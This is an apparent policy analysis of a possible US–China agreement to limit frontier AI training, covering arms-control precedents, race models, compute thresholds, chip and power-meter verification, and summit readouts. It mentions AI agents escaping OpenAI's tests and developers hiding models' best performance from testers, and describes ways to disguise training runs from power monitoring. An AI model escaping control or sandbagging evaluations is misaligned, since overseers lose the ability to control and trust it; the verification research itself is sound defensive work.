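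Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but failed to limit aircraft. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, so spies and newspapers could follow the work without inspections. The naval limits held back the building of large warships until the mid-1930s. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military production, and only intrusive visits would have revealed which they were doing. Britain resisted such visits because it did not want anyone to find out that its military stores were nearly empty.

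American and Soviet negotiators faced the same problem. A 1964 attempt similar to the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) had failed, and Coe and Vaynman attribute SALT I's success to better spy satellites, which could count missiles in fixed silos. The intermediate-range missiles that the two countries banned in 1987 were harder to watch because they were on mobile launchers. Washington first proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, then realised it could not accept them at its own sites. The final arrangement opened one production site to close inspection, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones.

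Like a battleship, a large data centre is huge and takes a long time to build, but the same chips can train a frontier model in the morning and answer customers' questions in the afternoon. An inspector who looked closely enough to tell the difference might learn how the company trains its models, or even copy a finished one. Missile inspections did not carry the risk that an inspector would leave with the weapon. Parrack warns that frontier labs are not on track to protect themselves against a hostile state, so companies would have good reason to fear such visits.

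Bargaining would be more uneven because American AI companies operate in a more open society than their Chinese competitors. During the Cold War, the United States wanted inspections partly because Moscow could learn a lot from American newspapers, while Washington learned much less about Soviet forces. Washington would probably again need more access than Beijing, and Chinese officials would see that demand as unfair.

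### Nothing as easy to count as missiles

Arms negotiators could at least count missiles. In 1972, SALT I froze land-based launchers at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union. Washington accepted the lower total because it was ahead in bombers and in missiles that carried several warheads. The freeze did not limit warheads, however, so both arsenals grew as each side later put more of them on each missile.

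AI has no equally obvious unit to limit. Governments could limit the number of chips, but newer chips do much more work than older ones. They could limit training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, but better methods and data produce more capable models from the same compute. In Epoch AI's data, the American company xAI used an estimated 80 times as much compute to train Grok 3, announced in February 2025, as the Chinese company Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking that November. Yet Kimi K2 Thinking scored higher, at about 145 to Grok 3's 139.

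Limiting what models can do would be closer to the purpose of an agreement, but test scores are easier to manipulate than missile counts. A developer could hide a model's best performance from testers, or give the model better tools after the test. Tests also cover only the skills that someone thought to include. Negotiators would first have to decide which of these imperfect measures both governments could accept, and each government would favour the one on which it was already strong.

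### The companies doing the work

The presidents would be bargaining over work done mostly by private companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other American companies compete with one another as well as with China, and Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba compete within China. New American models pushed Moonshot's Kimi K3 down to ninth place within two months of its release. The developers of those models would have wanted to beat one another even if Moonshot did not exist, so an agreement that removed the Chinese threat would leave that competition in place.

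*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of caution from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its caution, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of caution is also the probability that its AI works safely. If it doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster.

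The larger µ is, the more capability counts relative to risk-taking. Enmity, e, measures how much a team dislikes another team's success. At e = 0, a team does not care who wins, while at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then calculate how cautious each team will be when none can do better by changing its choice alone. For example, if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a caution of µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. The table applies their formulas with µ = 1.5.

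| What teams know about capability | Risk with 2 teams, e = 1 | Risk with 2 teams, e = 0.5 | Risk with 5 teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% | 0% | 70% |
| Only their own | 50% | 33% | 75% |
| Everyone's | 52% | 30% | 75% |

Less enmity makes the race safer in every row of the table, and extra teams make it more dangerous in these cases. Surprisingly, more knowledge can increase the risk. When teams know nothing about anyone's capability, they all choose the same moderate level of caution. When everyone's capability is public, the leader bases its caution on its lead over the second team, and takes almost no precautions if that lead is small.

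These percentages are not forecasts, because the model assumes a single race with one permanent winner, no government to enforce rules and no chance to respond to a rival's moves. Real developers release models every few months and can learn from accidents. The model still supports two opposite policies, extending the leader's lead or making losing matter less to it, because either would let the leader be more careful. The model also gives governments a reason to exchange methods for finding dangers without publishing exactly how close their companies are to each other.

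Parrack reports that American AI executives Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk called for "pacing" the frontier after several incidents with AI agents in the summer of 2026. Abu Baker argues that the first stages of a slowdown would need only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to coordinate. But competitors that agree to hold back products may face antitrust problems, and each would want proof that the others were complying. A promise between presidents would also need domestic rules to bind the developers who train the models.

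### Whether there is a race to win

Some critics think talk of a race makes the problem worse. Ryan Hass, who hosts the Brookings podcast, notes that the Trump administration uses the idea to justify more energy production and less regulation, although the two countries differ in strategy and goals. China puts more weight on using AI in factories, research, schools and government. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents in key sectors by 2027. A country that mainly wants to use AI widely gains less from having the best model, so its V in the game is smaller.

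Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but asks what a lead would bring. A slightly better model does not automatically win a war or make up for weaker manufacturing, energy supplies or alliances. He also asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage. These are good questions for anyone who puts a very high value on V, and Bessent does not answer them in his public remarks.

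Still, Chinese companies act as if the frontier matters. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far more than any earlier open-weight model, and Moonshot's advertising compared it with the best American models. Chan also told Congress that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack as well as defence. The two countries are not in exactly the same race, but they compete closely enough in frontier models for each to worry about the other.

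Others argue that the race is real but less urgent than officials think. Parrack says the United States can safely pace because its real advantage is in computing power, which a few slower months would not erase. Racing also hurts the racer. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months. In the game's first case, if such setbacks lowered a racing country's payoff by 5, racing while the other country paced would bring it 0, no more than pacing would. It would still race if it expected the other to, because racing would then bring it −13 and pacing −15.

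Parrack acknowledges that the plan could fail if export controls broke down or if China pooled its chips while American companies kept theirs separate. His estimate of research speed is also uncertain. But America's half-year lead in models and large advantage in computing power suggest that a pause of a month or two would not put China ahead. Trump's claim that slowing down would let China catch up is much stronger for a year-long pause.

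Both governments also have an interest in keeping control of their own systems. Xi says AI must stay under human control, and the agents that escaped from OpenAI's tests damaged American interests first. These incidents should raise estimates of p. By September they had persuaded several company leaders to ask for a slower pace, but neither president had joined them. So far each government has treated this shared interest as less important than keeping up with the other.

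Past rivals have agreed on limits without trusting each other. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that policymakers have often pursued disarmament, stability and their own advantage in the same agreement, and that President Richard Nixon did so in the 1972 treaty on missile defences. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) adds that Washington and Moscow also used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance. The United States and China might likewise share an interest in keeping dangerous models away from everyone else. But China could hardly say so in public while it presents itself as defending poorer countries' access to AI.

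Repeated meetings can make restraint easier because each country can respond if the other cheats. Suppose the two countries play the first version of the game every three months. A country that secretly races for one round gains 5, but then loses 8 in a single round of mutual racing. If the other country needs three rounds to notice, the cheater gains 15, and two rounds of mutual racing are needed to cancel that gain. Quick detection is therefore very important. Navies had years to notice a breach involving battleships, whereas a developer can train a new AI model in a few months, and an AI lead that kept growing might leave the other country unable to respond at all.

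The evidence does not support the claim that the race leaves Washington no choice about a short delay, but a long delay could outlast the American lead. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) believes that making superintelligent AI very safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than that lead. He would have the United States pause first to show that it was serious, negotiate with China, and resume as slowly as it safely could if the talks failed. Trump is very unlikely to begin that way. But if Lifland is right about the time needed, the United States would need China to accept a limit too, because its own lead is too short.

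## What a limit on frontier training would have to contain

Neither president has accepted any limit on frontier training, but writing one out shows what each government would have to give up, count and let the other side see. A minimal text could read:

> (1) Neither side will train an AI model with more than 10^27 arithmetic operations, or allow anyone under its jurisdiction to do so. (2) The total includes every stage of training, and the training of any earlier model whose parameters the developer reuses. (3) The limit covers companies, universities, government laboratories and armed forces. (4) Each side will declare every data centre that supplies more than 5 megawatts to AI chips, and will let the other side check what the chips are doing. (5) The limit lasts 12 months. The two sides may renew it at a different level, and either may leave after 60 days' notice.

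Negotiators would have trouble with every line, beginning with the choice of what to limit.

### What to limit

The draft limits training compute because a developer can calculate it before a run begins. The standard formula multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data, and then by six. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses the same formula. A model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens needs about 1.8 × 10^26 operations, so the draft would permit it. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those only the active parameters count.

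Without line 2, a developer could stop just below the limit and call the rest of the training a new run. Even with line 2, a company could still train a new model on an old one's answers without reusing any parameters, or improve a finished model's results by letting it work longer on each question.

Some proposals restrict how companies use AI in their own research. Anthropic's Dario Amodei worries most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better models with less and less human involvement. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law limiting the speed of this process. According to the text Lifland quotes, nobody could use a much stronger new model to improve future ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend the wait. If a company finished such a model on 1 March, its researchers would have to use an older one for this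 work until at least 30 April.

*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) distinguishes waits that cover only a company's internal use of a new model from "uniform" waits that also cover its customers. An agreement between the two countries would need the uniform kind. If the wait bound only the developer, a Chinese lab could rent a new American model and use it for research that the developer could not yet do.

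A waiting period would also give less time than Amodei wants. In September he hoped for "an extra year or two" to make models safer (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei, 2026). Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months, because research would continue with a model only slightly behind the newest. Lifland's estimates are similar but come from the same forecasting model, so they are not independent support.

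*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) instead proposes a cap on the share of a company's computing power used to make models more capable. In their example, a company cuts that share from 64% to 19% and uses the freed chips to serve customers and study safety. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay runaway self-improvement by about a year. Beijing would probably object that 15% of America's chips is many times 15% of China's.

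*Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* suggests the cruder measure of limiting how many gigawatts of new data centres each country may build. Compliance would be fairly easy to check by satellite. However, equal limits would preserve much of the American advantage in computing power, and they would not restrict how either country uses the chips it already has.

### How strict, for whom and for how long

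The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that studies the dangers of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require official approval for those above 10^22. Rahman cites estimates of 3.3 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-V3, released in 2024, and 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. The MIRI limit would therefore stop frontier training, since it would forbid even a run a third the size of DeepSeek-V3's. Frontier training could continue under a limit of 10^27, which would permit a run 15 times the size of GPT-5's.

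*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international control. Only four give a number for the largest permitted training run, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 floating-point operations. The limits differ so widely because nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a dangerous model.

A limit would have to cover other countries within a few years. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They propose that Washington and Beijing lead a council that brings in other states and uses export controls and sanctions against those that refuse. The limit would also have to cover armed forces from the start, since a limit on companies alone would encourage each government to move its largest training runs into secret military projects.

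MIRI's proposed halt could last for decades. It would end when researchers had a years-long record of solving alignment problems (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and governments had strong controls on misuse. These conditions are sensible, but someone has to decide when they have been met. If either government could veto that decision, the country that was behind would fear staying behind permanently. The draft's 12-month limit avoids that problem, but both sides could start enormous training runs as soon as it expired, so they would need to begin talks on renewal well before then.

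A country that left the agreement early would at least provide some warning. If it gave 60 days' notice and then spent 90 days on a training run, the other side would have about five months to respond.

### Proposals that set no limit

The most widely supported idea inside the AI companies is to build the tools for a slowdown before deciding whether to use them. In July 2026 more than 1,200 of their employees, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked Washington to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). OpenAI endorsed the statement and said the world would at some point need to pace AI progress (*Frontier Lab Employee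 Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But in November Amodei wrote that pausing was "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls firm, and he supports the three chip measures in the defence bill (Mowshowitz, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026).

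In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed relying on deterrence. They expect that if one country came close to dominating the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if those failed, with strikes on data centres. Fear of sabotage would discourage every country from trying. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

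Deterrence doesn't require an agreement, but it does require much of the same information as a treaty, because a government has to know what its rival is building before it can threaten to stop it. Without an agreed limit, one side might also attack a data centre that the other considers ordinary, and an attack on a nuclear power's territory could start a war. Sabotage may follow if diplomacy fails, but two presidents cannot present it as an outcome of their meeting.

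| Proposal | What it restricts | Level | Who would comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Nothing yet | None | Governments would develop the tools |
| Amodei | Use of new models in AI research | A wait of 60 to 90 days | Frontier companies, under US law |
| Larsen and Dean | Share of computing power for capability research | 15% | Frontier companies |
| Scher and colleagues | Training compute and some research | 10^24 operations | Nearly all countries |
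| *Superintelligence Strategy* | A bid for dominance | Unwritten | Any country that fears sabotage |

### Objections to slowing down

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". That means an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it, usually at the expense of smaller competitors. In October, Sacks had complained about Anthropic's draft bill, which treated every model above 10^25 operations as frontier. He said it would eventually cover much of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

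He has a point about the number. A training run of 10^25 operations would take one H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023, about 7 million hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that is $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. The charge fits the waiting period less well, because the wait would fall hardest on companies with the strongest new models, including Anthropic.

Opponents of regulation are not the only ones who suspect Anthropic's motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that competition could lead to the worst outcomes, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and doubts that the industry should police itself. This is a good reason to have public officials set the pace rather than leave it unlimited.

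Sacks also argued in August that a regulator, which he called "a DMV for AI" after the American offices that issue driving licences, would create long queues and handicap the United States against China, "which will not adopt the same constraints" (Fortune, 2026). This is an argument against the United States acting alone, and an agreement that bound both countries would answer it if Washington could tell whether China was complying.

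Others object to the powers a government would need. In September 2026 Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) calls the bill "comprehensive government control over AI and advanced computation". Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse a system that tracks chips and researchers, but reply that an unrestricted race could leave control of superintelligence with perhaps one to ten people. That reply is stronger if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon, which many of their critics doubt.

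The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Amodei is asking for far too little. As a first step, Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. Anthropic has also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Lifland estimates that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since the company's other research would continue.

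### Chips and power for one large run

Very large training runs are hard to hide because they need so many chips and so much electricity. An H100 running at 40% of its full speed, the share assumed earlier for H200s, does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 3.1 × 10^21 in 90 days. A run of 10^27 operations therefore needs about 320,000 chips to finish in 90 days. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the run needs about 450 megawatts, roughly half the output of a large nuclear reactor.

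Newer chips reduce these numbers. Nvidia's B200 is about 2.25 times as fast and uses perhaps 2 kilowatts, including servers and cooling. It also works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which developers can use for much of training. The table assumes that every run achieves 40% of the maximum speed and that splitting a run across sites wastes nothing.

| A run of 10^27 operations | Chips | Power | Each of ten equal sites |
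|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit, 90 days | 320,000 | 450 MW | 32,000 chips, 45 MW |
| B200, 16-bit, 90 days | 143,000 | 290 MW | 14,000 chips, 29 MW |
| B200, 8-bit, 90 days | 71,000 | 140 MW | 7,000 chips, 14 MW |
| B200, 8-bit, one year | 18,000 | 35 MW | 1,800 chips, 3.5 MW |

Splitting a run wastes some work, because the sites have to keep combining their results. If a tenth of the work were lost, each site would need 11% more chips. Rahman describes earlier research that found it technically feasible to link 23 large data centres across 4,800 km of fibre, so ten sites would not be an obstacle for a rich developer.

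The bottom row shows a gap in the draft. Ten sites of 3.5 megawatts each would fall below the 5-megawatt threshold for declaring a data centre, but together they could break the limit within a year. Lowering the threshold would help, but the two governments would then have to check thousands of small buildings. They would do better to track the chips as well.

### Why a fixed number loses force

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If that continues, a run of 10^27 operations three years from now will produce a model as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10^28 operations today. To keep models at the same level of ability, governments would have to lower the limit every year.

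| Years from now | Limit that holds ability constant | Power for a 90-day run on H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 450 MW |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^26 | 150 MW |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 50 MW |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^25 | 17 MW |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 6 MW |

Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of about seven on its own, according to research that Scher and colleagues cite. If AI systems speed up AI research, as Amodei says they have since the summer of 2026, the estimate of a third each year may be too slow.

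The threshold should fall over time to keep dangerous models under control, but to address Sacks's complaint and spare small companies as chips become cheaper, it should rise. Governments could reduce this conflict by setting two thresholds, banning runs above the higher one and requiring only that runs between the two be reported. MIRI also has two thresholds, but runs above its lower one would need approval and monitoring.

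MIRI would also ban research that makes frontier AI more efficient or more capable, since such research could advance AI even under a limit on computing power. Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, so intelligence agencies could track many of them. But developing a new method may take only a few people and a modest number of chips, and democracies would find it hard to enforce a ban on ideas. Renewing the limit on computing power every year at a lower level would be less thorough than banning research but much easier to accept.

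### Finding the chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between inspecting declared data centres to confirm that they do what their owners report and finding data centres that nobody declared. Finding undeclared sites is harder, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect this part of an agreement to fail first as the limit falls.

Partial **chip inventories** exist. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced AI processors, and only three companies make the fast memory they need, so governments could count most new chips at the factory. China's own chipmakers would need separate monitoring. Existing chips are harder to track. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think public information could account for much of the rest but would leave around a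 million chips unaccounted for, about three times as many as the 90-day run on H100s needs. Governments presumably know more than outside researchers do.

Response times could also help to prove where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is no more than 1,500 km from the server. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this method as new but unobtrusive, and recommends using export enforcement to test tools that broader AI agreements might need. If Congress passes the Chip Security Act, American companies will have to start tracking their chips even without such an agreement.

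Satellite images already work well for finding large sites. A data centre that uses 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 megawatts but none below. Electricity records point to the same large sites, although a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine can use a similar amount of power.

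A government that deliberately hid its chips could do better. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Under the same assumptions, a site with 100,000 H100s would take about 290 days to complete a training run of 10^27 operations. A site with 10,000 would take nearly eight years, and the model would be long out of date by then.

A 10^24 limit is much harder to police from above, because 320 H100s could reach it in 90 days with less than half a megawatt. MIRI would therefore require owners to put any group of more than 16 H100s in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s were worth about $500,000 in 2025 and would need five years to reach 10^24 operations. Rahman shows that a developer could use ordinary internet connections to link several groups that are each small enough to avoid this rule, and recommends that governments also limit the memory in unregistered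 groups. *The Closing Window* (2026) adds that internet providers could watch for suspicious data transfers, though a skilled operator might disguise them.

Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies are available now and may be the best hope of finding a small hidden project. Baker and colleagues also suggest interviewing staff. All three methods become less reliable when few people know the secret and those people are loyal. They would also work unevenly between the two countries, because a Chinese engineer who reported a state project to foreigners would take a much greater risk than an American who spoke to a newspaper.

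### Finding out what the chips do

Inspectors could soon visit declared data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls on-site inspection "currently deployable", citing the International Atomic Energy Agency's work, but warns that visits are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors can count machines and check seals, but without other tools they cannot tell whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one.

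**Power meters** might help detect training runs. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the building's electricity use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Serving customers produces a more irregular pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that tracks this rhythm from a meter on a building's main supply. Within five minutes, the software detected at least 96% of training runs whose operators did not try to hide them, with false alarms 1% of the time.

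The study then tested eight ways to hide the training. The most effective, which varied the amount of work in each step, evaded detection in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day the software still caught at least 87% of runs. In small experiments, hiding training this way required 93% to 267% more computing power to get an equally good model. These results are encouraging, but the power data came from a simulation. Power readings from a real data centre may be noisier, and some non-AI work produces a similar power pattern. The meter also cannot show whether a run is above or below 10^27 operations.

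Measuring the size of a training run would require **records of what the chips computed**, and these need the most development. Chips could keep a secure log of their own work, but Beijing would hardly trust a log from an Nvidia chip, nor would Washington trust one from a Huawei chip. Baker and colleagues propose attaching separate devices, examined by both sides, to the cables between chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sets out a design, still only a schematic, for a device that would record traffic between a data centre and the outside world for later checks.

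Inspectors could also repeat part of a declared run. The company would save copies of the model at regular intervals, together with the data it trained on. Inspectors would choose one interval at random, rerun it on a small cluster that both sides had secured, and see whether they got the same result. If the declared work did not account for all the electricity the data centre had used, they would ask what else the chips had been doing. Engineers have not yet solved several problems, such as how to detect data designed to fool the test.

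Domestic rules need similar records. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that even a waiting period depends on knowing what a company's chips are doing, because the company could otherwise continue the forbidden research on unchecked machines. Dean and Larsen (2026) think careful auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. Such audits would give the US government useful practice, but China would not accept an American auditor's findings.

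### What the presidents could order now

Today's verification methods might catch a careless violation of a 10^27 limit, but not a determined one. The presidents could still order a joint technical study of them without promising to limit anything. The employees' letter asked for roughly this, and Baker and colleagues recommend pilot projects and deliberate attempts to defeat each method.

The study could begin with power meters, since research on them most needs real data. Each country would provide one older data centre and use it to train a published open-weight model, so that neither exposed its best chips or methods. One team would alternate between training and ordinary work, sometimes trying to hide the training, while the other tried to detect it from the meter readings. After six months the teams would swap roles and publish their error rates. They could also agree on how to count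 operations in 8-bit training and in models that use only some of their parameters.

Each government has its own reason to take part in the study. Washington wants to know where exported chips go and who uses them. Beijing could gain an argument for looser export controls, because Baker and colleagues suggest that reliable checks on how buyers use the chips could replace some blanket bans. American officials should make clear at the start that they are not promising to loosen controls.

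Some in Washington will suspect that China wants to learn how to evade detection. That risk is real for satellite and intelligence methods, which the study should leave out. It is smaller for power meters, because Kimpson and colleagues have already published the method and the best way they found to evade it.

Each president could also order a confidential national register of data centres above 5 or 10 megawatts. Neither would have to show it to the other yet, but a government could not honestly declare its data centres later without knowing what it has. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with nearly the same access as employees. Trump therefore has less reason to resist independent checks inside AI companies than his remarks on regulation suggest.

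## Writing the outcome and checking that it is kept

Officials can easily forget a promise once the leaders have gone home. Whether they act on it depends partly on how the two governments wrote it down and partly on what happens in the first few weeks.

### From a remark to a treaty

The least binding outcome is a spoken remark, such as Trump's reference to "minimum guardrails" in Shenzhen. American officials learn from it what their president wants, but it doesn't commit China to anything because Beijing never agreed to the words.

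Most AI outcomes so far have appeared in parallel readouts, one from each government. Matching statements in the two readouts are not legally binding, but each government has told its own ministries the same thing, and each can quote the other's statement back to it.

Both governments issue a joint statement as a single text, so neither can later rely on its own version. Washington and Beijing issued one on climate policy, the Sunnylands Statement, in November 2023, the day before Biden and Xi met at Woodside. But officials have to agree on every word, and disagreement over what to call the technology would hold up a statement on AI unless they copied the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, in which each side set out some of its views in its own paragraphs.

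Signed agreements range from a memorandum of understanding, which usually describes procedures without creating legal duties, to a treaty, which needs the consent of two-thirds of the US Senate. Executive agreements fall between the two and bind the United States under international law without a Senate vote. Lawyers judge whether a text is binding by what the two sides intended and by its wording, not by its title. They check, for example, whether it says "shall" rather than "will" or "intends to".

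| Form | Example | What each government takes on | How it can back out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken remark | "Minimum guardrails", November 2026 | Nothing beyond the speaker's reputation | Describe the remark differently |
| Parallel readouts | The AI dialogue, September 2026 | A political promise, as far as the texts match | Follow its own version |
| Joint statement | Sunnylands Statement, 2023 | A political promise in one wording | Drop it openly or let it lapse |
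| Memorandum of understanding | The military memorandum promised in September 2026 | Procedures for officials, usually without legal force | Stop applying them |
| Binding agreement | US–Soviet Incidents at Sea agreement, 1972 | Duties under international law | Give notice, or break the law |

A memorandum between the two offices would suit the alert channel well, because the people who use the channel could correct the text after each test. Negotiators could spend a year writing a treaty instead without making the duty officers any easier to reach. A limit on training would need a stronger agreement, since each side would be giving up more.

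### The September texts side by side

The September outcome is the best-documented of the three in 2026. The American version is in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese version is the seventh item in the list Xinhua published a day later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes both.

| Point | White House text | Chinese text |
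|---|---|---|
| Technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| Dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish it | Agree to establish it |
| Offices, definition of an incident, opening date | None | None |

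Both governments promised the same two things and left out the same details.

The two sides differ on what to call the technology. Berkowitz reports that, according to the White House, they agreed on "super intelligence". But the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout, and Beijing was still using that term in November, so the agreement on the name is an American claim. The difference does little harm for now, but a later administration that dropped Trump's vocabulary might read "SI incidents" as covering only the most advanced systems, so a future text should define the term once.

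The dates also differ slightly. A session in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese. The difference did not matter, because no October session is known to have taken place.

Calling a body "established" also doesn't show that it has met. CBS News reported that the White House said in September that the Board of Trade had begun operating that week, but BigGo Finance dates the board's first meeting to 13 November. The date of a body's last meeting is better evidence that it is active.

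### May and November

The May accounts are much harder to match. Wang Yi briefed reporters on 15 May, and two days later the White House published *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). Harding (2026) summarises both accounts in *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, a paper for the American think tank the Heritage Foundation, and lists no AI item from either.

The dialogue became official on 19 May, when a Chinese spokesman answered a question about it (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Geopolitechs noted that the White House had still not formally announced it, although Trump and Bessent had discussed it on television. According to AI Safety in China, Bessent counted talks on "AI protocols" among the meeting's three most important achievements.

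The leaders may therefore have agreed on an item even if the first readout omits it. In his briefing, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Wang said that the diplomatic and trade teams would keep working to lengthen the list.

The only thing both governments confirmed in May was that they would talk. Bessent said the purpose was to keep models away from criminals and terrorists, but the spokesman's statement did not mention this and was about developing AI and governing it better. By September, the two governments' texts shared a purpose, but it was vaguer than Bessent's.

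The written record became less detailed again in November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) includes one sentence on AI, in which Xi said that the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI safety risks and make sure that AI stays under human control. It reports Trump's remarks on Taiwan and the wider relationship, but none from him on AI. It does not mention the dialogue or the incident channel, although Bessent had said nine days earlier that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

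The American account of the November outcome consists of two television interviews, Trump's on guardrails and Bessent's on military decisions. Reuters reports that Bessent described the military understanding as one of the trip's main achievements and said that competition over AI would not affect it. He may well be right about what Xi said, but an American diplomat who wanted to hold China to the understanding would have no Chinese statement to quote.

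| Meeting | American record on AI | Chinese record on AI | Confirmed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Interviews | A spokesman's statement | The governments will talk |
| Washington, September | Fact sheet | Published list of outcomes | A dialogue, its purpose, a November exchange and an incident channel |
| Shenzhen, November | Interviews | One sentence by Xi | At most, that people should stay in control |

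### Telling a commitment from a claim

The subject and verb of each sentence in a readout are the quickest guide to what the leaders agreed. In the Shenzhen account, "the two sides agreed" to map out an action plan for the relationship, whereas Xi "said" what the two sides should do about AI. Chinese officials choose such verbs carefully. A sentence that begins with one leader's name usually records only his position, even when the other leader nodded.

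The next step is to look for the same point in the other government's text. After the Beijing meeting, the White House announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon and that North Korea should give up its own. Davenport found that Chinese statements confirmed neither point. By September, the Chinese list of outcomes included the point that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons, but it did not include North Korea. The American claim about Iran had therefore become a shared position within four months, while the claim about North Korea apparently had not.

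The same could happen with the military understanding from Shenzhen. If China states in writing at Miami that people will order major military operations, the understanding Bessent described will have become a commitment. Until then, American officials should treat it as something they still need to confirm.

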